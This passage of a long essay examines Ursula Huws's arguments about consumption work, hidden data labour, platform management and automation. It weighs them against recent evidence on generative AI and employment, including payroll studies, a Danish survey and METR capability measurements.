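|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional reproductive labour | Washing the family's clothes | No | No |
| Domestic service for a household | A maid doing the washing | Yes | No |
| Work for a private service company | A job in a commercial laundry | Yes | Yes |
| Work for a public service or charity | A job in a public hospital's laundry | Yes | No |
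| Work in manufacturing | Making washing machines | Yes | Yes |
| Consumption work | Operating the machines in a launderette | No | Only indirectly |

The same activity can move between categories. Someone who looks after a neighbour's children as a favour does unpaid reproductive labour, while a nursery worker does paid work. Huws's example of consumption work online is the captcha, the small test people take to prove they are not robots. They are not paid for it, but they cannot use the website if they refuse, and this compulsion distinguishes it from volunteering.

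Marxists disagree about whether such work makes money for companies. The reviewer who faulted Huws's 2014 book for neglecting the falling rate of profit also objected to its account of consumption work. Once a customer has paid for flat-pack shelves, the reviewer argued, it makes no difference to the shop whether the customer builds them in one hour or three, or never builds them. The customer makes something useful but, on this view, creates no value for the seller, who has only removed a stage of paid work and so lowered the cost of the product.

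Huws largely accepts this objection in her 2024 table, where she describes consumption work as indirectly productive because it raises the productivity of paid workers without producing surplus value itself. For example, a cashier who supervises eight self-service tills handles more sales an hour than one who scans every item. The objection fits the captcha less neatly than the shelves, since the website's owner needs the visitor to finish the task. Even so, the owner saves on security but has no new product to sell.

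The two sides have similar implications for employment, since on either account the company needs fewer paid hours and the customer works more. This is good evidence that machines often leave part of a task for somebody to do. It does not support Huws's claim that paid work will return, because customers do that part unpaid, as when shoppers take over some of a cashier's job at a self-service till.

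### The data workers behind AI

AI systems also depend on work that their users rarely see. In *The Hidden Human Labor Behind AI*, Jaffe interviewed James Muldoon, who wrote *Feeding the Machine* with Callum Cant and Mark Graham. Muldoon had visited Kenya and Uganda for Fairwork, a research project that scores the conditions of digital work out of ten. He compared one company's centre to a "digital sweatshop". Staff there did data annotation, the labelling of material such as images and text so that developers can train AI on it. Content moderators look at violent and disturbing material to keep it from users of social networks or chatbots. Muldoon says technology companies send this work abroad because it costs less there and journalists are less likely to report on it.

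The link between AI and hidden labour here is Muldoon, Cant and Graham's. Huws does not make it in her 2024 interview, but Marie-Anne Dujarier and Frayssé do in their introduction to the same issue of Les Mondes du Travail. Citing the sociologist Antonio Casilli, they write that AI needs very repetitive human work, which companies regularly move to countries with cheap labour. Huws comes close when she mentions that Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform calls its workers "artificial artificial intelligence", but only as an example of confusing jargon.

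The case fits Huws's older work well. Ferreira (2017), in *Book Review*, notes that her 2014 book describes companies breaking creative work into micro-tasks that people around the world do for very little money. The case also fits her general claim that new technologies need new workers, who are often far from the people the technology displaces. But Muldoon's account gives no headcount, so it cannot show whether annotation creates nearly as many jobs as AI may remove.

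### Threats, algorithms and resistance

Huws and Frayssé agreed that threats to jobs can discipline staff even when the jobs stay. Huws adds that employers have always controlled permanent staff partly by placing lower-status workers beside them, and now use the self-employed this way. If so, a small number of insecure workers can weaken the position of the 61 per cent with permanent full-time jobs. This is plausible, but she offers no measurements of the effect.

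There is more evidence about management by software. Huws and colleagues found that the share of adults in Britain who used an app or website to learn of new tasks or record finished ones rose from 15.8 per cent in 2016 to 27.2 per cent in 2019. In eight countries, including Britain, most of these people did no platform work. Huws and co-authors (2018) argued in *New Technology, Work and Employment* that it no longer made sense to call platform work "atypical", because its features were spreading through the labour market. The cautions about online samples apply here too, but a practice common among ordinary employees is less likely to be a product of sampling than one confined to a few per cent of adults.

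Estimates of how tightly platforms control their workers vary with who is surveyed. For its 2026 report, Eurofound surveyed 3,830 people in 15 countries who worked for platforms entirely online. It placed 43 per cent under "comprehensive control", a combination of close surveillance, game-like incentives and little freedom. Eurofound recruited whoever it could reach, so the percentage may not hold for all such workers. In the Eurostat pilot, by contrast, three-quarters of platform workers chose their own hours and four-fifths could refuse a task without consequences. But that survey included people who sold goods or let rooms, whom platforms control less than they control drivers.

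Workers also resist. Craig Gent, whom Jaffe interviewed alongside Muldoon, studied warehouses where handheld scanners direct and monitor staff. Neither the workers nor their supervisors knew how the system set its targets. In one workplace, agency workers who earned 70 per cent of the regular staff's pay agreed among themselves to work at 70 per cent of the pace.

Uber provoked resistance well beyond its own trade. Huws told Les Mondes du Travail that doctors, nurses and teachers adopted the word "uberisation" for conditions in their own jobs that resembled a driver's, such as unpredictable hours and constant availability. A 2024 European directive, summarised by Eurofound, now supports some of the drivers' and riders' demands. It creates a presumption that platform workers are employees where the facts show direction and control, and gives them rights over automated management. Its effect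 will depend on how each country writes it into national law.

### What Huws wants governments to do

Ferreira complained that the 2014 book offered no solutions, but the surveys led Huws to propose some. In the 2017 report, she and her colleagues asked policymakers to clarify who counts as self-employed and to look into applying minimum wages to platform work. They also asked governments to consider giving platform workers rights over dismissal, insurance and customer ratings, and to investigate whether benefits could respond better to irregular earnings. The University of Hertfordshire (2017) announced the findings with a call for a new bill of workers' rights.

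These measures would regulate private platforms. Her 2020 book *Reinventing the Welfare State* goes further by proposing universal rights for workers and the use of platform technology, under public control, to improve and expand public services. A policy brief from the survey project, published by the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), likewise invites readers to imagine platforms that serve public policy without exploiting anyone.

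The proposals reflect Huws's view, stated at the end of her 2024 interview, that workers will be able to shape the future of work to the extent that they gain democratic access to decisions about it. On this view, a council that ran its own home-care platform could let carers and residents help decide how the software assigned visits and what the carers earned, though the council would still have to find the money to pay them.

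## How her argument fares against evidence on AI and jobs

Huws has said little in public about generative AI, the software that produces text, images and computer code on request. In her interview with Les Mondes du Travail, she likens current press articles on AI to those of 1978. She says that each wave of automation takes people by surprise and seems unprecedented. Policymakers then have to rely on shifting and often anecdotal evidence, because nobody has yet defined the new phenomena well enough to count them.

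She also complained about hype, telling Ling in June 2024 that she could not open her inbox without finding another email from the McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm, about how AI would cure cancer or dementia. She said people always bring out medicine to justify a new technology. In the same interview she said that mining ought to be automated out of existence, so she is not against automation as such. The journal she founded published *Artificial intelligence in the practice of work* by Heinlein and Huchler (2023), but the views in it are theirs.

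Neither interview contains an estimate of how many jobs generative AI will remove or create. Her case therefore rests on her older theory and on the historical comparison, which other scholars also make. In the LSE podcast *Will AI free us from work?*, the sociologist Judy Wajcman recalls hearing the same question about mass unemployment during the microelectronic revolution and complains that "we don’t learn from history".

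### What exposure figures measure

Many of the alarming numbers about AI measure exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks current AI could do or speed up. Dujarier and Frayssé cite one such figure in their introduction to the issue of *Les Mondes du Travail* that carries the Huws interview. It comes from the International Labour Organization's *Generative AI and Jobs* (2023), by Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond, which estimates that 0.4 per cent of jobs in poor countries and 5.5 per cent in rich ones are exposed. Clerical work is the most exposed, so women hold most of these jobs.

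The figures are the shares of jobs that AI could largely automate, but Dujarier and Frayssé present them as limited job losses. Employers might cut all of those jobs or hardly any. Even 5.5 per cent is not obviously small. If employers in Britain cut that share of jobs and nobody who lost one found another, unemployment would roughly double.

### Fewer openings for young workers

The clearest sign of actual job losses comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tracked the employment of millions of workers up to July 2025, using data from the payroll company ADP. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed, after the researchers allowed for changes that affected whole firms. The number of software developers of that age had fallen nearly 20 per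 cent from its peak in late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

Part of the 13 per cent relative fall may come from growth in less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 13 per cent of the jobs disappeared. The pattern remained when the researchers left out technology firms, which had hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. The losses were concentrated where people mostly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

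Most of this seems to have happened without dismissals. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) studied CVs and job advertisements from about 285,000 American firms. They treated a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for staff to build generative AI into its work. From early 2023, adopters employed fewer junior staff relative to other firms, mainly because they hired fewer, while senior employment kept growing. Adopters may differ from other firms in ways the data do not capture. Still, Huws and Stoddart described the same process in their 1979 leaflet, warning that employers would not replace women who left.

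The results fit poorly with another part of Huws's theory. She expects firms to automate first where workers are expensive and well organised, as printers and car workers were in the 1970s. Junior staff are the lowest-paid people in an office and seldom the best organised. Perhaps their tasks are the easiest for AI to do. Firms can also leave a vacancy unfilled more easily than they can dismiss an experienced employee, so weak bargaining power may now make a worker's job more vulnerable, at least at the start.

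There is also some evidence of direct displacement. Liu (2025), in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, cites research showing that freelance writers and translators lost work and income to chatbots. These losses are easy to miss because a client can stop sending work to a freelancer without laying anyone off. Liu also attributes 10,500 job cuts in the video game industry in 2023 to greater use of AI. This claim is harder to accept because the industry was also shrinking after its pandemic boom.

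*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 occupations exposed to AI, including teaching, journalism and software development. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in late 2023 and again in 2024, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3 per cent of their working time, but very little of the gain reached their pay.

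The Danish study also found that chatbots had created new tasks for 8.4 per cent of the workers, including some who did not use the tools themselves. Teachers, for example, had to check whether pupils had used ChatGPT for their homework. This is the kind of work that Huws accuses forecasters of leaving out. But these were new tasks for people who already had jobs, not new jobs, and a survey of people in work provides less evidence about graduates whom nobody hired.

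Together, these studies fit a redistribution of work better than a general loss of it. Within exposed occupations, employment has shifted from younger people to older ones. Young people have fewer entry-level jobs, and the payroll study does not show whether they found other work or what it paid.

### Total employment

By 2025 employment had not collapsed in Britain or the United States. According to the Office for National Statistics, 75.0 per cent of British people aged 16 to 64 were in work between July and September 2025, and unemployment was 5.0 per cent. Both figures are slightly higher than those Huws quoted in 2017. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put unemployment at 4.4 per cent in September 2025, somewhat higher than when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It is hard to attribute either country's rise in unemployment to AI. British employers, for instance, had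 been paying higher payroll taxes since April 2025.

Liu uses a weaker statistic, a rise of 4 million in the American labour force between the end of 2022 and September 2024. The labour force includes people looking for work, so it can grow while unemployment rises.

*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), by Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, comes closest to testing Huws's historical comparison. It compares how quickly the mix of occupations in the United States changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with how quickly it changed when office computers and the internet arrived. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the early internet years, but the change had begun before ChatGPT's release. The researchers found no discernible disruption across the economy as a whole.

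So far, AI looks much like Huws's "capitalism as usual". Stable total employment could still hide a small net loss, since the most exposed young workers are a small part of the workforce and normal changes in employment would be much larger than the effect. All these data also end in 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since.

### New demand without new jobs

Daniel Susskind, a British economist, explains why employment might hold up for two centuries and then fall. In *A World Without Work* (2020), he describes "task encroachment", in which machines take over more and more of the tasks people do. Susskind accepts that technology has always helped workers as well as replacing them. It makes people more productive at the tasks they keep, and it makes the economy richer, so customers buy more and want new things. But he argues that extra demand for goods creates more demand for human work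 only if people are better or cheaper than machines at the tasks involved.

Economists often accuse people who fear automation of the "lump of labour fallacy", the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. Huws makes much the same accusation against forecasters who count existing jobs. Susskind replies that the accusers can also be mistaken. They are right that the amount of work grows, but they assume that people will do the additional work. Demand for transport, for example, grew enormously in the twentieth century, but engines met it rather than horses.

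Susskind is arguing with economists in general, but his objection applies directly to Huws, because commodification explains where firms find new things to sell but not why they would need people to produce them. In her historical examples, firms clearly did need people. Factories needed workers to assemble washing machines, and telephone companies needed staff to answer customers' calls. Programming became a large occupation because the microprocessor of 1978 could not write its own programs.

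AI can now do a good deal of that programming. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that the horizon on its mostly software-based tasks was about an hour in March 2025. On a newer and harder set of tasks, public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If a company invents a new digital product today, AI may do much of the work to build it.

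The comparison with 1978 is therefore weaker than it was when Huws made it in 2024. Past technologies left many tasks that machines could not do, and displaced workers or their children moved into those. If AI learns new tasks faster than people can retrain for them, displaced workers may no longer be able to do this.

### From what AI can do to what firms use

METR's figures measure how well a model performs on a test. They don't show how many programmers a company can do without. A model that completes a 27-hour task half the time fails the other half, and someone has to find the failures. The longest horizons come from tasks with answers that a computer can check. At work, customers change their minds, instructions leave things out and much of the necessary knowledge is known only to colleagues.

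Old systems, habits and contracts also slow firms down, as in Huws's examples of inertia. The lack of a crisis may slow them too, since she thinks firms seldom adopt new technology in earnest without one. This would explain why capable software has had so little effect on total employment.

But it also makes the employment figures less reassuring, because on Huws's own account the real test may not have happened yet. If firms wait for a crisis before they reorganise, stable employment beforehand is a poor guide to what will happen when one comes. A recession would then give many firms a reason to cut staff at the same time, with better and cheaper AI than they had in 2025.

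### Why people might keep the work

One answer to Susskind is that as long as computing power is scarce, firms will use it where it earns them most, and may leave other tasks to people even if a machine could do them better. Economists call this comparative advantage. It keeps people in work but doesn't guarantee good pay. Suppose software can handle a customer's call for 50p. A person who takes ten calls an hour cannot earn more than £5 an hour for the same service, which is well below the British minimum wage. The employer could not legally keep that person on at that wage, so a falling price of AI could end the job even though comparative advantage still holds.

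Demand also matters. Liu describes research by the economist James Bessen on how employment in an automating industry can rise before it falls. When machines made cloth cheaper, people bought so much more of it that factories hired more workers. Once people had most of the cloth they wanted, further automation cut jobs. The same could happen with software. If AI halves the labour needed for each program, programmers keep their jobs as long as customers order twice as many programs. Nobody knows how much more demand for software can grow, and the fall in young developers' employment suggests that it has not grown fast enough to protect their jobs.

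Institutions can protect jobs for longer than costs alone would. A hospital may need a doctor's signature on a diagnosis, and a court may insist on a qualified lawyer. Dujarier and Frayssé say local job losses have not added up to losses across the economy partly because automation faces obstacles and spreads unevenly between industries. They give the example of lorry driving, which is more complex than people assumed when they confidently predicted driverless lorries. They also cite several studies that found automation's effect on employment to be neutral or positive, but most of these looked at robots and earlier software, so they cannot settle the argument about AI.

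People may also want some work done by other people. Parents may prefer a human nursery worker even if a machine is safe and cheap, and audiences pay to watch human musicians. Dujarier and Frayssé observe that predictions about the end of work leave out care and education at home, which nobody expects to disappear. The preference for people is probably the most durable answer to predictions of mass job loss, because it does not depend on machines being worse at the task. But it is doubtful that such work could employ most of the workforce, since care is often badly paid or unpaid and customers need an income to buy it.

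### Marx against Ricardo

Liu's article returns to the theory that Huws uses. Liu argues that displacement and insecure employment are part of how capitalism works, and that AI continues them. But Liu also distinguishes between workers losing their jobs and high unemployment across the economy, and finds that Marx and the earlier economist David Ricardo disagreed about high unemployment.

Ricardo first thought that machines would benefit everyone, because cheaper goods would leave people with money to spend on new things. He then saw that the owners of machines could gain while the workers lost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country produces goods worth £100 million, of which £60 million goes to wages and £40 million to profits and rent. After mechanisation it produces only £90 million, but profits and rent take £45 million. The owners are better off, so they have reason to mechanise,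 even though wages fall by a quarter to £45 million. In Ricardo's account, displaced workers find jobs again only if the owners spend their gains on something that needs labour, such as servants or a war.

Liu reads Marx as saying that high technological unemployment is unlikely under capitalism. Displaced workers form a "reserve army" who compete for jobs and push wages down. Expensive machines then become less attractive, and firms find new ways to make money from the cheap workers. Liu adds that capitalism cannot do without wage labour because, in Marx's theory, profit depends on it. Liu says Marx's prediction has held up so far.

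This puts Liu closer to Huws than to her opponents, although Liu argues through Marx and Ricardo and does not present the case as a reply to Huws. Their arguments share a weakness. Low wages deter a firm from buying an expensive robot, but they deter it much less from using software that costs a few pence per task, because wages cannot fall below what people need to live on. And even if capitalism as a whole needs workers to produce its profits, no single firm has a reason to hire people for that purpose. Ricardo's version does not assume that the system will preserve jobs. In his version, whether people find work depends on what the owners buy, and Liu accepts that on this view job creation could dwindle.

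### Lower pay instead of fewer jobs

Some critics of AI think the argument about unemployment misses the main danger. Blix and Glimmer argue in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that critics are right to rebut exaggerated claims about AI, but that ending the exaggeration would solve hardly any of the problems AI causes. Companies address those claims to investors and corporate customers, but workers hear them as a threat, much like a mandatory meeting where managers warn staff against joining a union.

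The threat can work even if the AI is mediocre, because an employer only has to believe that a cheaper and somewhat worse substitute exists. Blix and Glimmer compare this with IKEA furniture and fast fashion, which took over much of their markets without matching the quality of what they replaced. They imagine a licensed therapist overseeing ten chatbot conversations at once, and junior programmers with a few weeks' training whom firms can pay as unskilled labour. Both examples still involve jobs, but worse ones. Working Library's *Why We Fear AI*, a reader's notes on their book, quotes a related argument that "productivity" often stands for automated supervision and lower wages.

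Blix and Glimmer do not name Huws, and their criticism only partly applies to her. Her jokes about McKinsey and her comparison with old headlines deflate claims of mass job loss in the way they criticise. But she agreed with Frayssé that threats to jobs can discipline workers whether or not the jobs go, and she has never treated a high employment rate as proof that workers are doing well. Their argument extends hers to a technology she has said very little about.

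There is little evidence for it so far. Blix and Glimmer offer examples but no wage data. The Danish study found no fall in earnings by 2024, and in the American payroll data employers had adjusted mainly through the number of young people they employed, while pay had changed little. Freelancers are the exception, perhaps because they renegotiate their price with every job, while an employee's salary usually stays the same until the next pay round.
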